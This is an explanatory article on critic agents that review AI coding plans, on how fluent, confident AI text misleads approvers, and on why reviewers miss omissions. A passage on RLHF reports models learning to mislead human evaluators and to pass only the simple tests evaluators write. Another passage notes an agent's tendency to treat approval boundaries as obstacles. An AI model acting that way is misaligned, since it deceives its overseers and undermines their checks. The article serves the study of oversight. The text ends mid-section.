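# Independent critic agents for AI-generated plans, and how fluency misleads reviewers

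## How a critic agent reviews a plan before it is carried out

A critic agent is an AI system that looks for faults in what another AI system has written. Since 2025, several software companies have built critics into their programming tools, first to check finished code and then to check the plan that an AI agent writes before it starts work. Mistakes are easier to fix in a plan because nobody has built anything on it yet. But they can be hard to spot, because a plan can read well and contain no false statements, yet leave out something the finished product needs.

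### Language models, agents and plans

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a language model as a machine that predicts the next token, which is roughly a word. To write a page, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again. Developers first train the model on very large amounts of data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a second stage then rewards desirable outputs, such as answers that people prefer or that turn out to be correct. Writing token by token includes no separate step in which the model checks the finished text against a list of what it should contain. A model can do this check, but only if someone asks for it or training has instilled the habit.

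An AI agent is a model that developers have connected to tools such as memory, a web browser or a computer interface, so it can pursue a goal over many steps with little help. Coding agents read a project's files, run commands and change the code. Everything an agent reads and writes during a session has to fit into its context window, the stretch of text the model can take in at once. *Best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent Claude Code, warns that performance drops as the window fills, and that the model may start "forgetting" earlier instructions. A requirement the user mentioned only once, at the start of a long session, could easily be among them.

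Many coding agents now have a plan mode, in which the agent can read the project but not change it. The agent explores the files and writes a plan, the user corrects it, and work starts once the user approves it. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends planning first for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, but not for renames and obvious bug fixes. Anthropic's rule of thumb is to skip the plan if you could describe the change in one sentence.

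The usual argument for planning is that an agent that starts coding immediately may solve the wrong problem. GitHub, the code-hosting company, adds that later work builds on the agent's early decisions, so anyone who notices a bad assumption late must also fix the work that depends on it. A written plan also gives other people something to review. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* points out that without one, the details of a change stay in an engineer's head, and the first thing a reviewer sees is the finished code.

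### Planner, critic and approver

A plan review involves three roles. The planner is the agent that writes the plan. The critic is a separate model call or agent that looks for faults in the plan and does not carry out the task. The approver, which can be a person or an automated check, decides whether the work may go ahead. An approval gate is a point where work stops until an approver allows it to continue.

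Products divide these jobs differently. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, has a critic that cannot approve anything. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the critic can read the project but cannot edit it, and the main agent decides what to do with the feedback. In OpenAI's Auto-review, by contrast, a second agent allows or refuses each action that the company's coding agent, Codex, asks to take outside its sandbox (the restricted area in which it may act freely). Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI separates the two agents because it optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

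Separate critics are still the less common arrangement, at least in research. Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks*, went through 106 papers on systems that use several agents for software work. Nearly half of the systems, 49, gave their agents distinct roles. But in 36 an agent reviewed its own output, against 14 in which agents reviewed one another's and 5 in which people supplied the feedback. (One system can fall into more than one of these groups.)

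### An invented example: sharing test results by link

In this invented case, a health app lets patients read their laboratory results. Its owner asks an AI agent to plan a feature that would let patients share a result with a doctor by sending a link. The plan meets eight of the twelve requirements that apply, which are divided equally among security, privacy and release.

| Area | Requirement | In the plan? |
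|---|---|---|
| Security | Only the patient can create a link to their own results | Yes |
| Security | The doctor enters a one-time code before a result opens | Yes |
| Security | The app encrypts shared results in storage and in transit | Yes |
| Security | Every link expires after a set time | **No** |
| Privacy | The patient sees what the link will reveal, and agrees, before sending it | Yes |
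| Privacy | The link opens only the results the patient picked | Yes |
| Privacy | The app keeps an access log: who opened a result, and when | **No** |
| Privacy | The app deletes shared copies when the patient stops sharing | **No** |
| Release | Automated tests pass before release | Yes |
| Release | A small group of users gets the feature first | Yes |
| Release | The team gets an alert if errors rise after release | Yes |
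| Release | The team can undo the database change | **No** |

The plan is well organised and pleasant to read. Three of its sentences are these:

> Each link contains a long random string that no one can guess, and the doctor enters a one-time code before the result opens. The app stores an encrypted copy of each shared result for speed, and the patient can switch off sharing at any time. After the migration passes its tests on a copy of the live database, it moves the sharing settings into a new table and removes the old columns.

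An engineer could defend every sentence of this plan, but each leaves a gap. The first describes secure access but sets no expiry date, so a doctor who saw the patient once can still open the result five years later. In the second, switching off sharing closes the link but leaves the copy in storage. The third concerns a migration, a scripted change to the structure of a database. The team has tested applying the migration, but the plan includes no way to reverse it. If the release goes wrong after the old columns have been removed, the previous version of the app will look for data that no longer exist.

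The access log is different, because no sentence in the plan comes anywhere near it.

All four gaps are omissions, things the plan needed but does not contain. A commission is something in the plan that is wrong or should not be there. For example, if the planner had put the patient's name in the link's web address, a reviewer could have pointed to it.

The distinction is old in software. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, a 1976 paper by the IBM engineer Fagan, describes inspections in which reviewers marked each error as missing, wrong or extra. Missing items are omissions, and wrong or extra ones are commissions. Fagan's sample checklist for design logic has fourteen questions under "missing", four under "wrong" and one under "extra". When a team at the insurer Aetna inspected a program's design, most of the logic errors it found were missing items.

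*Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (2017) analysed defects that inspections had found in requirements documents, and omissions again outnumbered incorrect facts, by 76 to 46. The writers had left out business rules, the people or systems that would use a function, and which fields of a form were mandatory. These counts exclude any omissions the reviewers missed. Spreadsheets can have omissions too. *Classification of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes how the accounting firm KPMG found a client's model in which the increase in vehicle cost was blank until 2001, although another worksheet held figures for the earlier years.

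### One pass, step by step

Designers differ a good deal on what a critic receives at the start of a review. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a research critic that gets only two pieces of text, the history so far and the proposed next action. The critic has to judge whether the action is safe and valid and whether the other agent has fixed its earlier errors. GitHub's critic can also look through the project's code to see how a proposal fits in. Anthropic suggests giving a reviewer of finished code only the change and the criteria, without the reasoning behind the change, so that the reviewer judges the result on its own terms.

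For the health app, it would be sensible to give the critic the owner's original request, the plan, the twelve requirements and permission to read the existing code. The requirements make the biggest difference, because a critic with only the plan can't know that this owner requires an access log. It can still work out whether the one-time code would stop a stranger, and it may think of link expiry, since expiring links are common practice.

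The critic then reads and compares, and the wording of its instructions affects what it reports. Anthropic cautions that a reviewer asked to find gaps will generally report a few, even when the work has none. To reduce these false alarms, the company recommends telling the reviewer to flag only gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements. GitHub likewise configures its critic not to comment on style, naming or formatting.

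A critic's review has up to three parts: a verdict, a list of findings, and evidence for each finding. The research critic returns only a short critique and one word, APPROVE or REJECT. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* sets out a much more detailed format for reviewing code. Each finding needs a title of at most 80 characters, an explanation, a priority from 0 to 3, a confidence between 0 and 1, and the exact file and lines concerned. The review ends with an overall verdict on the patch (the proposed code change), either "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect", with its own explanation and confidence. The prompt includes a warning that comments with wrong line numbers will be rejected.

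Requiring a critic to cite line numbers is a good way to prevent invented faults, but it works better for errors in the text than for omissions. The missing access log has no line, so a critic filling in this form would have to cite a nearby passage that is itself fine. For an omission from a plan, the critic needs to cite the requirement and the place where a reader would expect the plan to address it. GitHub's critic gives each issue with its impact and a concrete fix, and sorts findings into blocking issues, non-blocking issues and suggestions. In that style, a critic reviewing the health app could usefully report, as a blocking issue, that links never expire, so a former doctor could open results years later. It might cite the passage on links, which covers the random string and the code but sets no lifetime, and propose giving each link a 30-day limit and refusing older ones.

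After the review, the result often goes straight back to the planner, which changes the plan and submits it again in a cycle known as the revision loop. In Copilot, the user sees the main agent's summary of the critique instead of the critique itself. This keeps the screen tidy, but the user reads the planner's account of what was wrong with its own work. OpenAI's sample script sends the result to people, posting each finding as a comment beside the relevant lines and the verdict as a separate comment. The script does not prevent anyone from merging a change after the verdict "patch is incorrect".

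A critic's verdict can also determine whether an answer is released. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* (2026) describes a critic for use in manufacturing, which takes a question, a candidate answer and the current state, and returns one of three decisions. "Accept" releases the answer with a record of the checks. "Revise" sends it back with a new instruction. "Escalate" gives a human operator the recommendation, the checks it failed and the minimum additional information needed to settle the matter. The critic must escalate after a fixed number of unsuccessful rounds. It may also compute an overall quality score between 0 and 1, but it can accept an answer only if every explicit check passes, however high the score. This rule is worth copying for plans. If the score were simply the share of requirements met, a health-app plan that met eleven out of twelve would score 0.92, even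 if the missing requirement was a way to undo the database change.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the critic fails. *Opera* (2026) presents a critic that only advises a coding agent, by adding notes to its conversation. If the critic times out or returns something unreadable, the agent's request goes through unchanged, so the critic can never block the work. OpenAI's sample script for GitHub skips the comments if the review file is missing, while its script for GitLab stops with an error. Continuing without the critic is reasonable when it only advises, but at an approval gate it would mean that a crash had the same effect as an approval.

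### From inspection meetings to built-in critics

Most of this procedure is older than language models. Fagan came to software from hardware engineering, where an error in a manufactured chip meant scrapping the parts, fixing the design and making them again. At IBM in the 1970s he applied the same thinking to programs. He recommended a team of about four: the designer, the coder, a tester and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project to preserve objectivity. The team studied the design beforehand with checklists of likely errors, then met for no more than two hours at a time. Fagan insisted that they use the meeting only to find errors, not to look for solutions. Each checkpoint had written exit criteria because, he argued, a checkpoint without them is too negotiable to be useful.

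Fagan estimated that fixing an error early costs a tenth to a hundredth as much as fixing it late. The ratio comes from large IBM systems and may be far off for an agent that can rewrite code in minutes. It is more plausible for an error such as deleting a database column, which is harder to undo.

Language models came into use as reviewers much later. OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries in 2022, and in 2024 it presented CriticGPT, a model trained to point out errors in code. By then models were also writing a good deal of the code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) justify automated review on the grounds that coding systems produce more than people can thoroughly check.

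Google added a critic to its coding agent Jules in August 2025. Korevec, Hassen and Zhang (2025), in *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally*, describe a reviewer that flags problems in a finished patch and returns it to Jules without fixing them. For example, it might flag a change that compiles but silently drops a required field. Google extended the critic to the planning stage in January 2026, when *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) announced a second agent to review every plan that goes ahead without a person's approval. OpenAI's Codex now posts reviews on proposed changes much as a colleague would, and Claude Code includes a review command that runs in a fresh context. GitHub introduced its critic in April 2026 and named it Rubber Duck, after programmers' habit of finding mistakes by explaining their code aloud to a rubber duck.

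These products keep Fagan's separation of finding problems from fixing them, but they vary in how closely they follow his last step, follow-up. Fagan made the moderator responsible for checking that the author had resolved every issue, and if the rework changed more than five percent of the material, the whole team inspected all of it again. Jules's code critic can review a corrected patch again. In Copilot, the agent that wrote the plan decides which criticisms to act on.

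## Why fluent and technical answers make people too confident

Whoever approves the health-app plan has to judge a feature that doesn't exist yet from a few pages of text. Checking every claim would take hours and some expert knowledge, so a busy approver is likely to rely partly on signs that are easy to notice, such as readable prose, a good length, the right technical terms and a confident tone. Human engineers who write clearly and in detail have often thought the work through, so these signs are useful for judging their plans. A language model can produce all of them even when its plan leaves out something necessary, such as an expiry date.

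Psychologists use "fluency" to mean how easily a person reads and takes in a text, whether or not the text is correct. Fluent answers also tend to be long, technical and confident in tone. If people trust such an answer more than a short, hesitant one, any of these features could be the reason, and only some experiments separate their effects.

### Ease of reading and the feeling of understanding

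*Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) tested fluency by varying the colour of text rather than the writing style. In the study, 229 undergraduates saw 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a screen. Some statements were in blue or red, which stood out against the white background, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. The students judged statements true more often when the colour was easy to see. The colours gave no information about geography, so ease of reading probably made the difference.

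The difference was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. The better-known effect of repetition, where people find a statement more believable if they have encountered it before, was about 0.49 in a pooled analysis of 70 studies. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement easier to process will probably make it seem truer. This may not apply to software plans, which give readers much more information to judge by than coloured city names do.

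An approver's confidence also depends on how well they believe they understand the plan, and people tend to overrate their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil measured this. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how 48 items such as zippers and can openers worked. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Researchers have since found the same overconfidence in experts.

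Rozenblit and Keil's result is relevant here because a plan largely describes a mechanism, though they didn't vary any text and so didn't test fluency itself. An approver who reads that the migration "moves the sharing settings into a new table and removes the old columns" may feel that they know how the release works. Yet they might be unable to explain, step by step, what the previous version of the app would read after a failed release. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that such illusions will grow as AI systems and search engines make answers easier to get, though this is a conjecture.

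### Technical detail that explains nothing

In the classic experiments on technical detail, Weisberg and colleagues gave people explanations of psychological findings. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the design. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones merely restated it. Each kind came in two versions, with and without neuroscience that added nothing to the explanation.

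One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. The neuroscience version of each added that brain scans pointed to circuitry in the frontal lobe.

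Weisberg and colleagues ran the experiment with 81 novices, 22 students from a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups rated the good explanations above the bad ones. But the irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations. It did not raise the experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones.

Later work supports a weaker version of this result. Väth and colleagues report that a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 people found a mild effect on laypeople. In their own online experiment with 430 people, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. But in their classes over the years, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2, and the good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and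 0.28 with it. The bad explanation stayed near zero either way. So irrelevant detail doesn't impress every audience, and it can put some readers off.

*Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* mentions follow-up work in which this effect depended on neither jargon nor the length of the explanation. Another follow-up, which Väth and colleagues cite, found that people in general prefer explanations that refer to more basic parts or processes, across several sciences. Length may still appeal to people in itself. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists studies in which people preferred longer explanations, and others in which they preferred an explanation that attached an empty label to the phenomenon.

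A plan can contain the same kind of detail without any false statement. Suppose the health app's owner asks whether shared results stay private after the patient stops sharing them, and the planner answers that the app encrypts every copy with 256-bit keys, which it changes every ninety days. This answer may well be true, and it is certainly at a more basic technical level than the question, but it doesn't address whether the app deletes the copies.

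### Longer answers and surer wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on AI text because it varied length and tone separately. The 301 participants read a question and a model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The questions were multiple-choice on academic subjects or short trivia. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old.

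In the first experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed participants the models' default explanations and measured how well participants' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Those probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached participants. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by being too confident.

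The second experiment used nine kinds of explanation, combining three levels of certainty ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure") with three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Explanations of the third length, about nine words, gave the answer and the level of certainty but no reasons.

Tone strongly affected participants' confidence, which was highest when the explanation sounded "sure", lower for "somewhat sure" and lowest for "not sure", for every model and both types of question. Long explanations also produced more confidence than short ones, and short ones more than bare answers. Short explanations differ from bare answers in giving reasons as well as in length, but long and short explanations both gave reasons. The longer text did not help participants spot errors. They scored 0.54 on telling right from wrong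 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Most participants were not experts in the subjects, and they could do little except read. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases. An experienced engineer is in a better position when reviewing a plan for their own system, but may not be when reviewing the privacy part of that plan.

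### People judging an agent's plan

One experiment comes closer to an approver's situation. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with a GPT-3.5-turbo agent that wrote plans for everyday tasks and then carried them out in a simulation. Three of the six tasks had a correct plan and three had a flawed one. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent while it worked, some could do both, and some could only watch.

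The table below covers the 63 people who could only watch. The figures for trust follow from the scores that He and colleagues report.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy euros and sell dollars | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
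| Book return flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Trust hardly varies, while success ranges from 0% to 98%. The participants are not to blame for all of this mismatch. The plan for the trip to Japan was fine, but the agent then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which nobody could have foreseen from the plan. The credit-card plan had a flaw but usually worked, and He and colleagues still counted trust in it as misplaced because they scored trust against the quality of the plan instead of the result.

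The currency task is the clearest case. The agent could carry out only one action for each main step of a plan, as the tutorial had explained. The plan put both transactions into one step, so the second never took place. Anyone checking the plan against the request would have found both transactions, and almost nine in ten people trusted it.

He and colleagues expected people who edited plans to become more critical of them. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. The researchers measured calibrated trust as the share of cases in which a person trusted a top-quality plan or distrusted a lesser one. This share averaged 0.50 in both groups that could edit, and 0.51 and 0.50 in the two that could not. Because three plans were good and three were flawed, a person who trusted all six would also have scored 0.50.

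Editing had mixed results. A few people split the overloaded step in the currency plan, which raised its success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. Others damaged correct plans, and the alarm plan's average score fell from a perfect 5 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other. People who could edit also reported more mental effort and less confidence in the planning, but they were no better at telling which plans were flawed.

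He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people by being plausible, since all six had a clear, logical structure and covered most of the request. One participant commented, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". This explanation is believable but untested, because the experiment had no clumsy plan with the same flaw for comparison. Some participants may have forgotten the rule about one action per step. Tiredness is less likely, as each person saw only six plans, far fewer than someone who approves an agent's requests all day.

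Longer and denser material may make this overconfidence worse. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports that people evaluating answers from several models over three rounds relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. But both the tasks and the scoring method changed between rounds, so the result can't be attributed to fluency alone.

### Training a model on human approval

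If readers give higher ratings to long, confident answers, a model trained on those ratings could learn to write longer and more confident ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this may be one reason why models' explanations sound more certain than their internal probabilities justify. The usual way to train a model on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect people's ratings of the model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings.

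In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects the people who check a model's outputs. They used it to train two small open models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write short programs. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged outputs from before and after the training, without being told which was which. The readers had three minutes for each answer. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on tests of their own.

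The training made people approve more outputs, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The rise came largely from errors that people no longer caught. Wen and colleagues measured the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accept as correct. It rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading task and from 29.6% to 47.9% on the programming task. The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% given in their summary are percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted about 60% more of the wrong outputs than before.

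The training changed many features of the outputs at once, and the changes differed between the two tasks. On the reading task, the change looks much like an increase in fluency. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. For example, one defended choice A at the start and choice B at the end. After training, the arguments were consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing.

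The programs, however, became harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students gave up on following the code and relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs tended to pass. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, yet failed the evaluator's first test. This probably resulted from how Wen and colleagues trained the model. They had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because they had noticed that people usually wrote only a couple of simple ones. The coding result is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to get past a particular kind of check, but not evidence about fluency.

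The student evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, but the extra effort did not protect them from being misled. Changing the reward helped much more. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness, people accepted wrong outputs far less often. The models were tiny by today's standards and the time limits were tight, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. But the same mechanism can operate in a model of any size if its reward comes from people who sometimes approve things for the wrong reasons.

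### How rewriting removes doubt

Text can also take on a confident tone by accident when an agent rewrites it. During a session, the agent turns the owner's messages into requirements, the requirements into a plan, and the plan into a summary for the approver. Any of these rewrites could change "the lawyers think thirty days is probably enough" to "a thirty-day limit meets the legal requirement".

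*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make changes of this kind by asking five models to paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One radiology report listed a chronic lung disease among the possible explanations for an enlarged space behind the breastbone, but a model's paraphrase gave the disease as the cause.

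Belem and colleagues compared thousands of sentences by having another model pick which version in each pair expressed more certainty. They checked the model's choices against those of 129 people. The model matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual did, although the people agreed only weakly with one another.

Averaged over the tasks, the five models changed the level of certainty in 30% to 49% of sentences. The highest rate, about 75%, came from rewriting scientific findings as newspaper reports. The rates for medical sentences were lower, between 12.5% and 38%. Most models made sentences more certain about one and a half to two times as often as they made them less certain. Exceptions included Llama 3.3, which weakened medical statements more often than it strengthened them. Larger models did not solve the problem, as Claude Opus 4.7 still changed the certainty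 of 56% of the sentences it turned into news.

When sentences were paraphrased repeatedly, most of the change in certainty in scientific sentences happened the first time. Medical sentences kept becoming more certain, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Belem and colleagues think this may be because the medical sentences started with about three times as many hedging words.

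The researchers measured the texts but not how much readers trusted them. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, however, the difference between "I am sure" and "I am somewhat sure" was enough to change readers' confidence, so it would be surprising if these shifts had no effect. Copilot's summaries of its critic's findings are an obvious place to look for such shifts. The risk there may be that a firm objection becomes a mild one, since Belem and colleagues also found changes in that direction.

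### When good writing is a fair sign

It can still be rational to trust a well-written text. *Reversing the Truth Effect* argues that people rely on fluency because they have learned from experience that fluent statements tend to be true. In one of its experiments, participants who first went through a learning phase in which fluent statements tended to be false later judged fluent statements to be true less often. People who had learned this from colour contrast also applied it to statements that were fluent because they had seen them before. The habit is evidently flexible, and people are right to keep it where good writing and good work go together.

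In the reading task in the study by Wen and colleagues, a self-contradictory argument was a good sign of a wrong answer before the training, and evaluators used it to catch errors. The training then removed the contradictions and left the errors. A sign like this is useful only while it differs between good work and bad. All six plans in the study by He and colleagues were neatly structured, so their neatness could not help anyone pick out the three with flaws. Similarly, if an approver reads plans from a single agent and every plan is tidy, tidiness cannot help the approver judge any one of them, though it may have been quite informative when the plans came from the approver's colleagues.

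Asking agents to write badly would be a poor remedy for overconfidence, because clear writing also helps reviewers find mistakes. When the programs in the study by Wen and colleagues were well divided into functions, evaluators could easily find the function containing the mistake. If the health-app plan were muddled, its approver would be less impressed but would also have more trouble noticing that encrypted copies stay in storage.

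### What can help the reader

The most direct remedy is for the model to state its doubts. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching a model's wording to its internal probability, with "I am not sure" for doubtful answers and "I am sure" for likely ones. They kept only the trials in which the two happened to match. In those trials, people's confidence was closer to the true rate of correct answers, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own final answers did not improve, because they knew too little about the topics to replace an answer they doubted. An approver, however, can send a doubtful plan back without knowing how to fix it.

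Uncertainty is much harder to state for a plan than for a trivia answer, because a plan contains dozens of decisions and no single probability covers them all. Omissions are also a problem because they leave nothing to mark as uncertain. The planner could usefully mark the thirty-day limit as a guess, but the plan has no sentence about an access log. Marking some statements as uncertain might even make the approver more confident that nothing else was wrong.

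Doubts people have already expressed are easier to protect. Belem and colleagues added prompt instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original level of certainty. Together, these instructions cut the rate of distortion from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news reports. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, but about 40% of sentences still changed. For a plan review, it would be simpler and safer to show the approver the owner's original wording next to the planner's version, at least for hedged requirements.

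Expertise helps reviewers only if it is real. In the experiments by Weisberg and colleagues, irrelevant details about brain circuitry did not mislead neuroscientists. But in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers on it. A privacy specialist is therefore a better choice to review the privacy part of a plan than someone who merely feels comfortable with the subject.

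Rozenblit and Keil's procedure suggests another remedy, which is to have approvers explain part of the plan before they accept it. In the original experiments, people rated their own understanding lower after writing an explanation. Writing one might not help approvers find faults in plans, since plan editing made people less confident without making them more accurate. A specific question would probably work better than a general request. For example, an approver asked to write down what happens to the stored copy of a result when the patient stops sharing would search the plan and find no answer. A question could expose the problem with the access log only if somebody first thought to ask it.

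## Why missing requirements are harder to find than wrong statements

An approver who doubts a statement in the health-app plan can check that sentence. No sentence mentions the missing access log, so somebody has to think of access logs and then search the plan for one. Several recent experiments found that AI critics miss far more omissions than wrong statements, but that they do better when they work through a list.

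### A reviewer can question only what it can name

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) formalize this difficulty in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They imagine a reviewer who has a draft list and can ask a perfect judge whether any given item belongs on it. The reviewer can find every wrong item by asking about each entry in the draft, but has to think of a missing item before asking about it.

The proof compares two cases that differ only in something the draft omits. Suppose two owners order the same health app and receive the same plan, which has no access log. One owner requires an access log and the other doesn't, but they agree about everything in the plan. A reviewer who asks about each item in the plan gets identical answers from both owners, so only a question about access logs can show which owner's plan is incomplete. The same is true of every other item the plan might lack, so the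 reviewer would have to ask about all of them to be certain that nothing is missing. That is possible when the items come from a short list of words, but not for a plan, because nobody can write down every requirement a plan might need.

Outside information about the complete list can partly solve the problem. If the owner says that twelve requirements apply and the reviewer can confirm only eight, four must be missing, though the reviewer still has to work out which four. The argument is about certainty, so it doesn't mean that reviewers never notice omissions. Human reviewers face the same limit as language models.

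A review that only removes errors can therefore improve a plan without making it more complete. If the health-app plan also contained two features that should not be there, a critic could find and delete both, and the plan would still meet only eight of the twelve requirements. Further rounds of the same review would change nothing, because everything left in the plan would belong there.

Chen and colleagues report a possible case from a system that writes school test questions and their answer keys. The errors in its keys included 316 missing answers and 33 wrong ones. As the system reviewed its own keys, wrong answers became rarer and missing answers more common. The evidence is weak because a commercial AI grader sorted the errors, and on a second run it repeated only 25% of its fail verdicts on these questions.

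### Planted extras and planted gaps

To test the argument, Chen and colleagues gave models 240 answer keys, each listing the words that can express a certain meaning according to WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms. Each key had a complete version, one with two wrong words added and one with two correct words removed. The models had to say which words to remove and which to add. The table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model.

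| Reviewer | Planted wrong words caught | Planted omissions recovered | Additions proposed per complete key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models caught planted wrong words six to seven times as often as planted omissions. For the largest model, the ratio was only 2.3, but that model also proposed about five times as many additions to keys that were already complete. A reviewer that suggests enough words will include some of the missing ones by chance.

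WordNet lacks some synonyms, so a few of the additions counted as needless may have been correct. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with lists that had an exact answer. The reviewer, GPT-5.1, received 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a key meant to list every word that fit the rule. It only had to go through the 15 words to find an omission.

GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the planted wrong words and 64% of the planted omissions, but it also proposed removals for 64% of the correct keys and additions for 54% of them. After subtracting these false alarms, the researchers credited it with 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for omissions, and the 9 could be chance. On the synonym keys, the figures were 20 points for wrong words and minus 27 for omissions, meaning that GPT-5.1 proposed additions to complete keys more often than it recovered the words missing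 from incomplete ones. The subtraction is harsh on the reviewer, since any addition to a complete key counts as a false alarm while only the right word counts as a recovery, but GPT-5.1 still clearly had more trouble with omissions than with wrong words.

The six-to-seven-fold difference comes from small models given only the task and the key, so applying the ratio to current products would be a mistake. Chen and colleagues suggest the difference could shrink if reviewers knew how many items to expect, had a checklist of categories, or worked alongside an independent model.

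### Judging items is easier than listing them

A critic that has to name missing items needs to be good at producing lists. Chen and colleagues compared two tasks using the same kind of 15-word list. A model either judged each word separately against the rule or listed all the words that fitted it. They scored both with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the right items and includes few wrong ones. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 0.60 for judging and 0.26 for listing. The largest scored 0.77 and 0.48.

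The models interpreted the rules correctly but did badly at producing the whole list in one go. When the researchers asked the three smaller models to write each rule as a line or two of code, the code picked out the right words almost without error, with F1 scores between 0.98 and 1.00.

These tests did not allow reasoning, the intermediate text that many models can write before they answer. When reasoning was allowed on the word lists, GPT-5.1's listing score rose from 0.67 to 0.98, and its gap between judging and listing fell from 0.26 to 0.01, which is too small to distinguish from zero. For Claude Opus 4.8, the gap fell from 0.08 to about 0.04. A model that can reason can apply the rule to one word at a time, which turns listing into a series of judgements.

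Reasoning helped less reliably when the models had to write tests for a program. With no short rule to follow, the model has to work out what the program should do from a written description. Reasoning cut Opus 4.8's gap from 0.27 to 0.10 but did not help GPT-5.1. Planning a health app is more like writing tests than finding double letters, because no rule generates everything the app needs. Chen and colleagues used reasoning only for listing and test writing, so it is unclear how much it would help a reviewer find planted omissions.

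### Missing lines in poems and code

An earlier experiment found a similar weakness in a much easier task. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked for the missing lines. The 4,302 examples consisted of poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub. A simple program could solve all of them by comparing the two versions.

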